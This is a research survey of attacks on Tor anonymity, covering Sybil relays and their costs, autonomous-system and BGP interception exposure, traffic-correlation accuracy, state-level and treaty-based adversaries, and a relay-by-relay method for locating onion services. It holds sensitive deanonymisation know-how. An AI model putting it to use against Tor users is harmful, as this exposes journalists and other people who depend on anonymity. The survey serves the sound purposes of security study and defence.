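The known cases may also make these methods look more effective than they are. In their talk proposal *Protecting the Tor network from Sybil attacks*, Winter, Ensafi and colleagues (2015) observed that most of the attacks seen until then had been careless and that the authorities had quickly blocked them. More skilful attacks might have gone unnoticed. The proposal also explained that many defences designed for other networks do not work for Tor because they look for Sybils by analysing who trusts whom, and Tor relays have no such relationships.

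Another approach is to ask operators to identify themselves. In July 2020, nusenu proposed requiring a verified email address for guards and exits, plus a verified postal address for anyone with at least 0.5% of guard or exit capacity. The postal address rule would have applied to about 30 operators. At the time, relays with some contact details provided 71% of guard capacity and 89% of exit capacity, but nobody had verified those details.

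Pascal Terjan objected that 50 relays with 0.49% each would add up to 24.5% while each stayed below the threshold, unless someone could show that they had one owner. nusenu (2020), in *>23% Tor exit relay capacity found to be malicious*, agreed that attackers would pretend not to be a group but thought it was worth making them spend the extra time and money to do so. nusenu also conceded that a well-funded attacker could rent an office to get an address verified. Others worried that the rules would put off honest volunteers who value their privacy.

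The Tor Project had a related idea to cap the total influence of relays whose operators it did not know. With a 25% cap, unknown Sybils could never exceed that share, however many there were. The hard part would then be deciding who counts as known. gk wanted staff to get to know operators through the community rather than by checking identity documents, but KAX17's apparent presence on a mailing list suggests that a hostile operator could join the community too.

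A participant in the same 2020 discussion suggested limiting the share of relays in any one autonomous system, so that attackers would have to deal with many hosting companies. This would have hindered the 2014 group more than KAX17, which was already using more than 50 autonomous systems.

### What another identity costs

None of these measures makes a Sybil attack impossible, so their value depends on how much they raise its cost. One of the simplest is a limit on how many relays the directory authorities accept from a single IPv4 address. The authorities raised this limit from two to four on 2 February 2023, and to eight at the end of June, because addresses were scarce.

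Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, modelled how this changed an attacker's costs. Suppose that an address costs K, that running one relay costs c, and that the limit is k relays per address. An attacker who wants g relays then pays

A(k) = K × ⌈g/k⌉ + g × c,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of addresses. The attacker in the model wants a quarter of all hidden-service directories. In the two weeks before the first change, a median of 2,814 relays had that role, so the attacker would need to add 938.

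If an address costs five times as much as running a relay, the attack costs 5 × 469 + 938 = 3,283 in units of c under a limit of two, and 5 × 118 + 938 = 1,528 under a limit of eight. Raising the limit from two to eight therefore makes the attack 53.5% cheaper. The last three columns of the table show the saving relative to a limit of two at different price ratios.

| Relays allowed per address | Addresses needed | Saving if K = c | Saving if K = 5c | Saving if K = 20c |
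|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 469 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 235 | 16.6% | 35.6% | 45.4% |
| 8 | 118 | 24.9% | 53.5% | 68.0% |

Maleki and colleagues found no published figure for the cost of running a relay that they could compare with the price of an address, so they report a range, from 8% to 72%, for price ratios between 0.25 and 50. The more expensive addresses are, the more an attacker saves by sharing them, so the scarcity that led Tor to relax the limit also makes relaxing it more useful to an attacker. In the model, only a limit of one relay per address would entirely remove the advantage of sharing, but it would also force honest operators with several relays to buy more addresses.

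The calculation assumes that the honest network stayed the size it was before the change. By late August 2023 the number of directory relays had risen to about 4,340, so an attacker would have needed more relays to reach a quarter. If an address and a relay cost the same, the attack would then have cost 15.6% more than in February, despite the looser limit. If an address cost five times as much as a relay, the attack would still have cost 28.4% less than in February. Maleki and colleagues do not claim that the higher limit caused the growth, or that anyone exploited it.

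A cost that falls on each identity separately cannot be shared in this way. nusenu's verified email requirement comes close to being such a cost, because someone posing as 50 operators would need 50 addresses. But it would add little to the total expense, because Maleki and colleagues cite prices from 2013–14 at which a thousand email accounts cost $5.

The model applies only to roles that Tor assigns per relay, such as hidden-service directory. An operator who splits one fast machine into eight guards or exits gains no traffic, because their share depends on bandwidth. In an attack like the one in 2014, the higher limit would make the directory relays cheaper, but the attacker would still have to pay for 6.4% of guard capacity. The attacker would also need addresses in at least two /16 ranges to get past the subnet rule.

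## How much Tor traffic can one network operator see?

To link a Tor user to a website, a network must carry traffic on both sides of the circuit. Internet routes often differ by direction, so four routes matter: P1 from the user to the guard, P2 from the guard back to the user, P3 from the exit to the website, and P4 from the website back to the exit. If each stands for the set of autonomous systems (ASes) that the traffic crosses, an AS can watch both sides if it belongs to

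(P1 ∪ P2) ∩ (P3 ∪ P4).

The operator's network must lie on at least one of the two routes between user and guard, and on at least one of the two between exit and website.

Take Birch and Elm from the invented network of seven relays. Suppose a student rents Birch in Frankfurt, a library runs Elm in Toronto, the user is in Lisbon and the website is in São Paulo. Tor allows this pair, because the relays share no declared family and their addresses begin with 10.2 and 10.4. They are also in different countries, which Tor doesn't check. But the user's provider and the library's provider both buy long-distance transit from the same carrier, here called Northline:

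- user's provider → Northline → Birch's hosting company
- Elm's hosting company → Northline → website's hosting company

Northline therefore carries traffic on both sides of the circuit.

Estimates of how often this happens run from under 1% to over 98%, largely because researchers have counted different things. Some count the circuits on which any AS lies on both sides. Others count only the circuits on which one particular AS does, or the users it catches at least once over weeks or months. An AS that sees both sides of a small share of circuits can still catch a large share of users at least once, as hostile relays do.

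### From single circuits to months of use

Nick Feamster and Roger Dingledine made the first estimate in 2004, using BGP routing tables to work out which ASes the traffic would cross. According to *An Extended View on Measuring Tor AS-level Adversaries* (Gegenhuber, Maier and colleagues, 2024), they found a 10% to 30% chance that the same AS lay on both sides of a circuit, and concluded that choosing relays from different address ranges did not ensure different networks. They also argued that spreading relays around the world could raise this chance, because longer routes cross more ASes and so are more likely to share one.

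In 2009 Matthew Edman and Paul Syverson refined the method and concluded that the earlier study had underestimated the threat. Both studies treated every AS as a potential spy, which is useful for assessing Tor as a whole, but a user is more likely to worry about a particular company or agency, and about what happens over months of use.

*Users Get Routed* (Johnson, Wacek and colleagues, 2013) measured how long a given kind of user could use Tor before a given adversary was in a position to see both ends of one of their streams. (A stream is a single connection to a website or other service, and several can share a circuit.) Its simulator replayed archived Tor consensuses and chose relays as a real client would. Three of the five user models were built from 20-minute sessions recorded on the live network and replayed on a weekly schedule. The other two each take one of those three, the Typical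 model, and move all its traffic to a different port, the number that identifies which service on a server the user wants.

| User model | What the user does | Streams per week | Addresses contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Email and chat, calendar and documents, Facebook and web searches, every day | 2,632 | 205 |
| IRC | Chats on one server, 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays | 135 | 1 |
| BitTorrent | Downloads a file from many peers, midnight to 6 a.m. at weekends | 6,768 | 171 |
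| WorstPort | As Typical, but on a port that exits with only 20% of exit bandwidth accept | 2,632 | 205 |
| BestPort | As Typical, but on the standard port for encrypted websites, which exits with 93% accept | 2,632 | 205 |

When an adversary ran one fast guard and one fast exit, the median time until a user's first stream passed through both was under 70 days in every model. Most of that time went by before the user chose the hostile guard, which took a median of 50 to 60 days, compared with under two and a half days for the hostile exit. WorstPort and BitTorrent users did worse than Typical users because fewer exits accepted their traffic, which made the hostile exit a larger share of those they could use.

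To model network adversaries, the researchers dropped the two port variants and placed the other users in five popular provider networks, four German and one Italian. They predicted the routes from a map of 44,605 ASes. For each activity and location, they excluded ASes that contained the user or the destination, picked the remaining AS that lay on both sides of the most streams, and simulated three months of use. The table shows the best and worst locations.

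| User model | Exposed within one day, worst location | Exposed within three months, worst location | Exposed within three months, best location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 45.9% | over 98% | 44% |
| IRC | 64.9% | over 98% | over 50%, half of them by day 44 or sooner |
| BitTorrent | 76.4% | over 98% | 38% |

In the worst location, a single company could have caught nearly every user, but it was on both sides of only a small part of their traffic. The median user there had 1.6% of streams exposed in the Typical model, 5.1% in IRC and 0.6% in BitTorrent. Fixed guards explain much of the difference between the share of users caught and the share of traffic exposed. A client's route to its guard stays roughly the same for weeks. A company on that route only has to wait until it is also on the exit side, which usually happens soon. If the company isn't on the route, the user is safe from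 it until the client changes guard or the route changes. Johnson and colleagues saw many first exposures in the early days, then few until clients began replacing their guards after 30 days.

An IRC user makes few connections, which helps against hostile relays. But those connections all go to one server, so a carrier close to that server is on the exit side of almost every one. Someone who visits many sites exposes a smaller share of their exit traffic to any one carrier.

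Controlling a second AS makes an adversary much stronger. At the best location, an adversary with the top two ASes instead of only the top one exposed 122% more Typical users within 30 days, 156% more BitTorrent users and 66% more IRC users. The median time to a Typical user's first exposure fell from more than three months to one day. Such an adversary is realistic because many companies run several ASes.

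Johnson and colleagues used Tor's old schedule, in which clients had three guards and replaced them often, so the three-month figures would probably be lower today. Guard replacement doesn't affect the one-day figures, although a client with two guards has fewer entry routes that a carrier could be on. The study also assumed that an adversary who saw both ends of a connection would always match them correctly.

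### Routes that differ, change and can be diverted

Internet routing is less orderly than a fixed map suggests, and *RAPTOR* (Sun, Edmundson and colleagues, 2015) showed three ways this helps an AS observe Tor traffic.

First, traffic often returns by a different route. When a user downloads a file, data flows to the user and short acknowledgements flow back to report how much has arrived. An AS that carries only the acknowledgements can still follow the download, because Tor's encryption doesn't cover the TCP headers, which contain running byte counts. The researchers used these counts to work out how many bytes each flow had moved in each interval, and compared the two ends. It made little difference whether the observer saw data or acknowledgements at either end.

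Routes also change from day to day as links fail and networks sign new contracts. If a client keeps the same guard for months, different carriers can observe its traffic to that guard over time. To measure this, Sun and colleagues traced routes daily for three weeks between 70 ASes: 10 with many Tor clients, 25 that together had about half of guard bandwidth, 25 that together had about half of exit bandwidth, and 10 with popular destinations. These gave 62,500 combinations of client, guard, exit and destination.

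| What counts as exposure | Circuits with one AS on both sides |
|---|---|
| Traffic from user to website only, first day | 12.8% |
| Traffic in either direction, first day | 21.3% |
| Traffic in either direction, over three weeks | 31.8% |

These figures count every AS as an adversary and weight every combination equally. Gegenhuber and colleagues note that real clients pick some relays far more often than others, and think the true share was probably lower.

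The study also found that, for 91% of all pairs of guard and exit, the carrier NTT could watch both sides for at least one combination of user and destination. This does not mean that NTT saw 91% of Tor traffic or anything close to it.

An AS can also divert traffic to itself. Networks mostly accept what their neighbours announce over BGP without checking it, and when two announcements cover the same address, routers use the more specific one. In a hijack, an AS announces someone else's addresses as its own. If those include a guard's address, the AS collects the IP addresses of users who try to connect to the guard, but their connections soon fail. In an interception, the AS passes the traffic on to the guard, so the connections stay up and the AS can keep observing them.

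Sun and colleagues intercepted traffic from their 50 test clients to a guard they had set up. One AS announced a block of 512 addresses containing the guard. Twenty seconds after the clients began downloading, a second AS announced the half of the block containing the guard. About 35 seconds later, the traffic had moved to the second AS. The downloads continued, and the researchers matched 90% of the clients to the right server. More than 90% of the address blocks that contained Tor relays were large enough for this kind of attack.

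Hijacks had already affected Tor relays by then. In April 2014 the Indonesian operator Indosat announced 417,038 blocks of addresses instead of its usual 300 or so, covering 44 relays, 38 of them guards. That year someone also hijacked a block containing another guard, in Montreal, as part of a scheme to steal bitcoins. Sun and colleagues do not claim that anyone was targeting Tor users, but neither the Tor community nor researchers had noticed that relays were affected.

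Interception is most useful to an attacker who can already see traffic to a website and knows which guard a visitor uses. It lets the attacker also see the traffic between the visitor and that guard. The leaks described in Perry's proposal on path restrictions therefore also help with interception, because an attacker who learns the guard knows which addresses to announce.

### Checking predictions against real routes

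Most of these studies predicted routes instead of observing them, and the predictions are often wrong. *Defending Tor from Network Adversaries* (Juen, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) compared predicted routes with measurements from 28 relays, whose operators ran traceroute, a tool that lists the routers along a route. The relays had 23% of Tor's guard capacity and 26% of its exit capacity. Of about 17 million traces, 5.3 million gave a complete list of the ASes on the route, and the standard prediction algorithm's best guess exactly matched about a fifth of those lists.

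The errors nearly cancelled out in the total. In the traces, some AS was on both sides of 10.9% of simulated streams, and the best guesses gave about 11%. But the two methods agreed on the AS for only 2.6% of streams. Predictions of this kind may therefore give a fair idea of how many streams are exposed, but they are a poor guide to which company could watch a given user. More cautious predictions also greatly overestimate exposure. When Juen and colleagues counted an AS as present if it was on either of the two most likely routes, predicted exposure rose to nearly 28%.

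The method predicted that 35% to 40% of streams would have an internet exchange point (IXP) on both sides, but the traces found this for fewer than 1%. It counted every IXP where two neighbouring ASes might meet, although they may exchange most of their traffic elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues had also included every candidate, so their results for IXPs are probably much too high. They had found IXPs about as dangerous as ASes in the worst location but much less dangerous in the best, where fewer than 20% of users were exposed within three months.

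The traces covered only traffic leaving Tor, from guard to user and from exit to website, so the 10.9% figure misses any AS that saw one side of a circuit only through traffic entering Tor. In Juen and colleagues' predictions, counting both directions raised exposure from about 12% to 21.6%. Sun and colleagues' traces showed a similar rise, from 12.8% to 21.3%. The match is encouraging but not conclusive, because the samples differ so much. Both results suggest that around 2014, roughly one circuit in five had some AS that could watch both sides.

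Later researchers traced routes on a larger scale with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of more than 11,000 measuring devices. Wilfried Mayer, Georg Merzdovnik and Edgar Weippl developed the method in 2020, and Gegenhuber and colleagues repeated and extended it in 2022. They traced all four routes between clients, guards, exits and popular websites, and weighted each by the chance that a client would choose the relay at its end. They then multiplied an AS's share of the entry side by its share of the exit side.

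In one example the client was at the researchers' own institute in Austria and the destination was a copy of the Tor Project's website at Hetzner, a German hosting company. Hetzner was naturally on every route to the site. It also hosted relays with 22.4% of guard weight, so it could watch both sides of

0.224 × 1.00 = 22.4%

of circuits. The large carrier Level 3 was on 33% of the entry routes, but neither it nor any other AS reached 1% for both sides together. When the client used IPv6, which fewer relays support, Hetzner's share rose to 35%, and three carriers had between 1.5% and 3.4%.

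Hetzner can see both ends of a circuit when it hosts both the guard and the website, even if it carries no long-distance transit. Tor's family and subnet rules can't prevent this because they compare relays only with other relays. At a 22.4% share, about 40% of users would have at least one of their two guards at Hetzner (1 − 0.776²). If those users visited a site hosted there many times, on average at least half of their circuits to it would begin and end in Hetzner's network.

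Across all the German and American clients, a few large carriers and Hetzner could watch both sides of the connection for many combinations of client and website, and this had changed little since 2020. Exit relays had become somewhat more concentrated, with five ASes hosting more than half of exit weight in 2022, down from eight in 2020, even though the number of exits had grown by 60%.

The traced routes are also incomplete. RIPE Atlas had devices in networks with only about 43% of exit weight, so the researchers could not trace routes from most exits to websites. They traced routes from websites to all exits, but only once per pair of ASes, so the data don't capture route changes like those Sun and colleagues observed over three weeks.

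### A score for each carrier

*Who Carries Tor* (Wang and Cho, 2026) uses a somewhat less realistic method but covers a longer period. It scores every AS by how much Tor depended on it from 2015 to 2025, using BGP tables from four collection points that each receive routes from many networks. Each of those networks is a vantage point, and the tables show its route to every AS that hosts relays.

Suppose three hosting companies, P, Q and R, have 60%, 30% and 10% of exit weight. For each vantage point, we add up the exit weight it reaches through a given carrier. We then drop the highest and lowest totals, which may come from vantage points unusually near to or far from the carrier, and average the rest. The table shows this calculation for five vantage points, first with equal numbers of addresses at each company and then with four times as many at P as at each of the others.

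| Vantage point | Companies reached through the carrier | Result, equal address space | Result, P has four times the addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P and Q | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 2 | P | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 3 | P | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 4 | Q | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 5 | none | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.50** | **0.61** |

The last column matters because Wang and Cho's formula multiplies each host's weight by the size of its address space. This stops a network from raising its score by splitting its addresses into many small blocks. It also means the carrier's score can rise from 0.50 to 0.61 with no increase in Tor traffic.

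Dependence on any one carrier has fallen on the entry side. Level 3 scored 0.15 in 2015 and Telia peaked at about 0.13 between 2020 and 2022, but no AS has exceeded 0.08 since 2023. Wang and Cho attribute these shifts mainly to mergers and new routing arrangements among the largest carriers, which relay operators cannot control.

On the exit side, by contrast, the Dutch network SURF's score rose from near zero to 0.59 in the snapshot for 1 January 2024. It rose because Hart voor Internetvrijheid, a Dutch charity that promotes internet freedom, had expanded from fewer than 20 relays to over 300 fast ones, all in one AS that reached the rest of the internet through SURF. This also raised the score of GTT, which supplied transit to SURF, to 0.15.

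Wang and Cho interpret the score of 0.59 as nearly three in five weighted paths to exits. In their chart, the charity has at most about 20% of exit bandwidth, so 0.59 is not its share of Tor's exit traffic. The weighting by address space probably explains much of the gap. Wang and Cho also warn that the method can inflate the scores of networks that both host relays and carry traffic for others.

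Even if SURF's exit score of 0.59 is taken at face value, SURF could have watched both ends of at most 4.7% of circuits (0.59 × 0.08), assuming the two sides were independent, because no AS scored above 0.08 on the entry side. But if a user's own internet connection ran through SURF, it was certain to see the entry side, so that user's risk depended only on the exit score. Concentration also makes the network fragile, because a fault at one carrier could cut off every relay behind it.

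Global averages can hide large local differences. In Wang and Cho's figures for entry relays in Malaysia, the Hong Kong carrier PCCW scored 0.907 in August 2025 and 0.459 a month later, after relays in several networks it served had shrunk or left. Such swings should be interpreted cautiously because a country's score may rest on few vantage points, but they fit Johnson and colleagues' finding that location matters a great deal.

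A carrier that can watch only a small share of circuits may still be able to observe a much larger share of users over time. Suppose a carrier is on 8% of entry routes and 8% of exit routes, and the two are independent. It can then watch both ends of 0.64% of circuits. But if each user has two guards, the carrier is on the route to at least one guard for about 15% of users, and most of them will eventually build a circuit through that guard with an exit route the carrier is also on. After 50 circuits per user, the carrier could have watched both ends of at least one circuit for about 13% of all users.

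Dejaeghere and colleagues found this kind of build-up using an updated version of Johnson and colleagues' simulation software. They simulated 10,000 clients visiting 100 popular sites for four weeks, around each of four dates between 2021 and 2023 when Tor removed outdated relays. The adversaries were either the two ASes that appeared most often on both sides or the three best-placed organisations running several IXPs.

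Removing honest relays helps such adversaries slightly, because it forces clients to choose new guards. The 2021 removal exposed about 1% more clients to the two ASes, and the 2023 removal about 0.3% more. Without the 2021 removal, the same share of clients would have been exposed four days later, because relays leave all the time and each departure sends some clients to a new guard.

The share of clients exposed to the two ASes was high even without the removals. Dejaeghere and colleagues attribute this to the internet's reliance on a few very large carriers, such as Hurricane Electric and Level 3. They also found that Tor's paths were more concentrated among the top ASes than among the top relays. These simulations again used predicted routes. Errors in those predictions affect both sides of the comparison, so the simulations are better evidence for the small effect of a removal than for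 the overall level of risk or which carriers are involved.

### Can a network match what it sees?

An AS that carries both ends of a circuit still has to match them. Perry thinks this is harder for networks than for relays, because a network carries a user's circuits mixed together in one connection. He thinks the mixing makes a difference even for users with little concurrent activity, but his proposal on path restrictions gives no figures. The mixing is also limited, because the circuits in that connection normally all come from one user's client.

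Sun and colleagues' experiments show that, in favourable conditions, a network operator can see enough traffic to match Tor clients to the servers they use. They had 50 clients each download a 100-megabyte file from a different server over the live Tor network, and recorded the packets at both ends. On average, they could match about 80% of the clients to the right server after one minute and 95% after five. They made no false matches, and the remaining 5% were clients they could not match to any server.

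A long, steady download is much easier to recognise than a few seconds of web browsing, and these clients were only downloading. Matching clients to servers was harder in the interception experiment because all 50 clients shared one guard and so tended to download at similar speeds. Accuracy fell to 90%, and 2% of clients were matched to the wrong server. Sun and colleagues think so many simultaneous downloads through one guard would be very unlikely in practice.

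Fifty clients are also too few to show what would happen among the thousands of flows that a large carrier might have to compare. With 50 clients and 50 servers there are 2,450 wrong pairs. Finding no false match among them is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true error rate as high as 0.15% per pair. The expected number of false matches is that rate multiplied by the number of candidates:

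| Flows compared with one exit flow | False matches at 0.15% | False matches at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 10 |

At the higher false-positive rate, a carrier searching 10,000 flows would find the right user among about 15 wrong ones, which would give it only a list of suspects. At the lower rate, it would usually find only the right user, which is accurate enough to be useful for mass surveillance. The experiment's results are consistent with both rates.

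Methods for correlating traffic have improved since 2015. Gegenhuber and colleagues describe earlier techniques as weak or as needing a lot of traffic or time. They say DeepCorr, a machine-learning system that Milad Nasr and colleagues published in 2018, performs drastically better. An attacker also may not need every packet. In *Traffic correlation using netflows*, the Tor Project discusses research on matching Tor flows using netflow logs, which are summaries of connections that routers can keep, and welcomes work on attacks that don't need to see the whole flow at each end.

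An observer can also reduce false matches by comparing traffic over several visits or by starting with fewer candidates. If 15 users match one visit to a website by chance, few of them are likely to match the next, provided that the errors are independent. If the observer already knows which guard the visitor uses, it might have to compare 20 flows instead of 10,000. It would then expect only 0.03 false matches, even at the higher error rate.

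## What can a state, or states acting together, see and demand?

A carrier such as Northline can watch only the traffic that crosses its own network, but a state can give orders to every carrier, hosting company and relay operator on its territory and ask other states to do the same on theirs. Researchers call such an opponent a state-level adversary, but they define its limits differently, and their estimates depend heavily on the definition.

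### Four ways to reach a circuit

In the earlier example, a user in Lisbon visits a website in São Paulo through Birch, a guard in Frankfurt, and Elm, an exit in Toronto. We assume here that Northline, which carries traffic on both sides of the circuit, has its head office in the United States. A state could gain access to this circuit in four ways.

| What the state does | Example | Main limit |
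|---|---|---|
| Watches networks on its own territory | Portugal records traffic at the user's internet provider | It sees only what crosses its territory |
| Orders a host or operator to hand over data | A German court orders Birch's hosting company to record the relay's connections | The company can hand over only what it has recorded |
| Reaches a company abroad through the company's home state | US authorities demand data from Northline's equipment in Frankfurt | The law of the home state may not reach that far |
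| Gets help from another state | Portugal asks Canada to have Elm's connections recorded | The other state may be slow or refuse |

The circuit touches four countries, but an observer can see both sides of it without help from all four. Portugal already sees the user's side, so it needs only one partner that can see the exit side, which could be Canada or Brazil. The United States could see both sides through Northline alone, although the user, the website and both relays are in other countries.

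Time is a bigger obstacle to a state than distance. An ordinary circuit lasts about ten minutes, and relays discard their record of it when it closes (Constantinides and Rahimi, 2026, *The Cost of Stability*). A court order or a request to another government will therefore rarely reveal anything about a past circuit unless somebody was recording it at the time. A state has more time when connections last longer. A client keeps its guards for months, and an onion service keeps some circuits open for most of a day.

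### What the user's own state can see

In *Measuring and mitigating AS-level adversaries against Tor* (2015), Nithyanand, Starov and colleagues tested Tor from Brazil, China, France, Germany, Iran, Italy, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used one connection in each country to load that country's 100 most popular websites and 100 sites that a censor might block. They recorded the circuits Tor built, predicted the routes in both directions and checked who could watch traffic both between the user and Tor and between Tor and the website.

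| Who is watching | Circuits exposed |
|---|---|
| A single AS | up to 40% |
| Several ASes with the same owner | up to 42% |
| All ASes operating in the user's country | up to 85% |

Common ownership of networks made little difference to exposure overall, but in Brazil and Germany it exposed 8% to 10% more websites because a few large telecoms groups own many networks there. Exposure to states was twice as high as exposure to companies.

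The state-level adversary in this study can observe the traffic of every AS that operates in the user's country. A circuit counts as exposed if at least one of those ASes is on the entry side and at least one, possibly a different one, is on the exit side. The entry side almost always meets this condition because the user's provider operates in the user's country. The 85% therefore in effect measures how often the connection between the exit and the website involved a network that operates in that country.

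That is common for popular websites, because many of them are close to their users. Of the sites tested from the United States, 95% made requests to networks inside the country, compared with 57% in Russia and 47% in China. Someone who mostly visits foreign sites would probably be less exposed to their own state. The definition also includes an international carrier that operates in the user's country, even if its equipment elsewhere handles the connection. But it leaves out foreign states, so it would not cover what the United States could learn from Northline about the user in Lisbon.

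Predicting routes also raises the figures. Nithyanand and colleagues could not know which route the traffic took, so they considered every route that fitted a standard model of how networks choose, and counted a circuit as exposed if any combination of those routes had a common observer. Of 20,000 circuits they had flagged as exposed to network operators, only 25% were exposed on every combination. If that proportion also holds for the live tests, about 10% of all circuits were exposed to an operator whichever of the predicted routes the traffic took (0.25 × 0.40). The route measurements of Juen and Sun give an estimate of roughly one in five, which lies between this and the 40%.

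These figures date from 2015, when Tor had about 6,000 relays, and come from test clients with three guards each. The gap between companies and states will probably last longer than the exact percentages, because it depends mainly on where users and popular websites are.

Exposure also varied within countries. In simulations from 100 ASes in each country, fewer than 10% of guard and exit pairs were safe for 8% of the combinations of user location and website in China and Iran. For another 18% of combinations, every pair was safe, meaning that none had a common observer. With a single guard, more than 15% of combinations had no safe pair, because a client whose only guard is behind the wrong carrier cannot avoid that carrier. Two guards were almost as good as three. The researchers then built Astoria, a client that looks for safe pairs.

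### Treaties and undersea cables

One of the models in *Avoiding The Man on the Wire* (2015) treats every country as a separate adversary, not only the user's own, and assumes that each country's positions in the network are known exactly. A user who expects two countries to work together can merge them into one adversary. This leaves open which countries the user should merge.

Mutual legal assistance treaties commit states to helping one another in criminal investigations, for example by collecting evidence. Cortes (2015) imagines a corrupt Australian police agency pursuing a journalist in New York. The journalist's traffic passes through relays in Canada, Finland and Malaysia on its way to a source in Australia. The agency has no power over those relays, but it can use treaties to follow the circuit from one country to the next.

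In *20,000 In League Under the Sea* (2015), Jaggard, Johnson and colleagues made the first attempt to measure how much such treaties could add to an adversary's view of Tor. They combined 559 treaties with data on 222 undersea cables, which had a total capacity of about 722,000 gigabits per second. For each country, they added up the capacity of all cables that landed there or in a country with which it had a treaty.

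Eleven countries could reach at least 550,000 gigabits per second in this way, or about three quarters of the total. One of them was Switzerland, which has no coast and therefore no cable landings, but whose treaty partners control most of the capacity.

Capacity is only a rough proxy for power, so Jaggard and colleagues also tested how many Tor paths an adversary could watch. To avoid arguments about what real governments can do, they invented three adversaries by combining countries at random within set limits:

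- The large adversary consisted of Australia, Guatemala, Japan, Singapore and Spain, and had 48 treaty partners.
- The medium adversary consisted of Ecuador, Fiji, Guam and Qatar, and had five partners.
- The small adversary consisted of 14 countries and territories with little cable capacity, such as Albania and Tanzania, and had eight partners.

The researchers took measured routes from 57 relays to addresses across the internet and joined them in pairs, one for each side of a circuit. The table shows the share of these pairs in which each adversary could watch both routes.

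| What the adversary can use | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what it sees itself | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Also the findings of any partner that sees both sides | 66.0% | 9.8% | 0.5% |
| Its own view of one side and a partner's view of the other | 24.8% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| All of these | 73.7% | 10.3% | 0.6% |

Treaties raised the large adversary's share from 1.9% to 73.7%. Most of the increase came from partners that could already watch both sides of a connection and only had to pass on what they found. These partners included the United States, the United Kingdom, France and China. The true maximum is higher, because the 73.7% figure excludes cases in which two partners each saw one side and pooled their information.

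The number of countries in a group is a poor predictor of the share of paths it can watch. The small adversary and its partners, 22 countries in all, could watch 0.6% of paths. The medium adversary and its partners, only nine countries but including the United Kingdom, could watch 10.3%.

Treaties do not guarantee help. They differ in their exceptions and in the evidence they cover, and courts have never tested some of them. Jaggard and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation 10,000 times, giving each partner an even chance of cooperating. The large adversary's median share was then 31.7%, with 12.7% at the 10th percentile and 72.0% at the 90th. For the medium adversary, the 10th percentile was 0.1%, while the median and the 90th percentile were both about 10%. This pattern suggests that a single partner provided almost all of the medium adversary's reach.

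The percentages do not apply directly to Tor users because the test gave every path equal weight, used each relay as both a guard and an exit, and assumed that traffic returned by the same route. The test is better evidence of how much treaties could add than of how much traffic any real government can watch. Still, it shows that relays in different countries may offer little extra protection if those countries answer one another's requests.

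### Three quarters of the weight in fourteen countries

Some states also share intelligence without going through courts. The signals intelligence agencies of the Fourteen Eyes countries cooperate with one another. These countries are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. In a snapshot of the Tor network from 30 November 2025, Constantinides and Rahimi found that relays in these countries had about 75% of the selection probability for guards and the same share for middle relays.

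If a client draws its relays independently, the probability that both the guard and the middle are in the group is

0.75² ≈ 56%.

Onion services use longer chains. A service keeps a chain of four relays open to each of its introduction points, the relays where visitors ask to be put in touch with it. If the 75% figure holds for all four positions, the probability that the whole chain is in the group is

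0.75⁴ ≈ 32%.

Correlating web traffic requires seeing both the guard and the exit. The snapshot covers only guards and middles, so neither figure is the share of web traffic that the fourteen countries could correlate.

A relay's hosting country also doesn't show who can watch the relay or give orders about it. *A traffic analysis attack against Introduction Protocol and Onion Services* (Constantinides and Vassiliou, 2026) used the same snapshot and explicitly made no claims about surveillance capabilities, legal authority or actual cooperation. Birch is in Frankfurt, but that doesn't mean that a German agency is recording its traffic, that a German court would order its host to do so, or that Germany would share the results with Canada. Intelligence agencies that exchange information about terrorism might not do so for an ordinary criminal case.

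The same uncertainty applies to the other 25%. A relay in Brazil may belong to an American hosting company or connect through an American carrier, or Brazil may have a treaty with one of the fourteen. So the 75% measures where the machines are, and is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the group could reach.

### Tracing an onion service one relay at a time

Constantinides and Rahimi also tested what an observer could do with access to several relays in turn. The observer starts with only the public address of an onion service. The service's descriptor lists its introduction points, and the observer tries to trace the four-relay chain from one of them back to the service.

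The observer repeatedly asks to contact the service while recording which addresses the introduction point sends data to. Each attempt lasts about a second. The next relay in the chain must be among those addresses every time, while the destinations of unrelated traffic vary. Once only one address appears in every recording, the observer repeats the process at that relay. When the observer does this at the guard, the remaining address is the service's own.

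In one run, the introduction point sent data to 81 addresses during the first attempt. After three attempts, ten or fewer candidates remained, and after eight, only the right one was left. Another run took 324 attempts to narrow 84 candidates to one, probably because a few other connections were active almost constantly. Repeated attempts are feasible because a service normally keeps the chain for 18 to 24 hours.

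The researchers ran the test nine times between 7 and 10 January 2026, against an onion service of their own on the live network. All nine runs found the service. They estimated the time for a run with N attempts as

T = N × 31 seconds + 4v,

where v is the time needed to gain access to each relay. Most of the 31 seconds is a pause between attempts, which an attacker could shorten. The median run needed 260 attempts, so with instant access it would take 2.2 hours.

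| Time to gain access to each relay | Median run | Slowest run | Runs finished within 18 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 6.6 hours | 9 of 9 |
| 1 hour | 6.2 hours | 10.6 hours | 9 of 9 |
| 4 hours | 18.2 hours | 22.6 hours | 4 of 9 |

The experiment could not measure the access time, which is why it matters so much. The researchers ran all four relays themselves and forced their service to build its chain through them, to imitate a state that could get the same view from a hosting company or internet provider. The runs are good evidence that traffic at one relay can reveal the next, at least on relays of the sizes tested, which did not include the very largest. They don't show whether a state could get access to four relays in turn, possibly in four countries, within a day.

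A new treaty request for each relay would almost certainly take too long. The attack is more plausible for states that already have equipment at large hosting companies. As a worst case, suppose that the fourteen countries had instant access to every relay on their territory. A service normally has three introduction points, and the chains to them share a guard. If the other relays were independent draws, the probability that at least one chain was entirely in the group would be

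0.75 × (1 − (1 − 0.75³)³) ≈ 61%.

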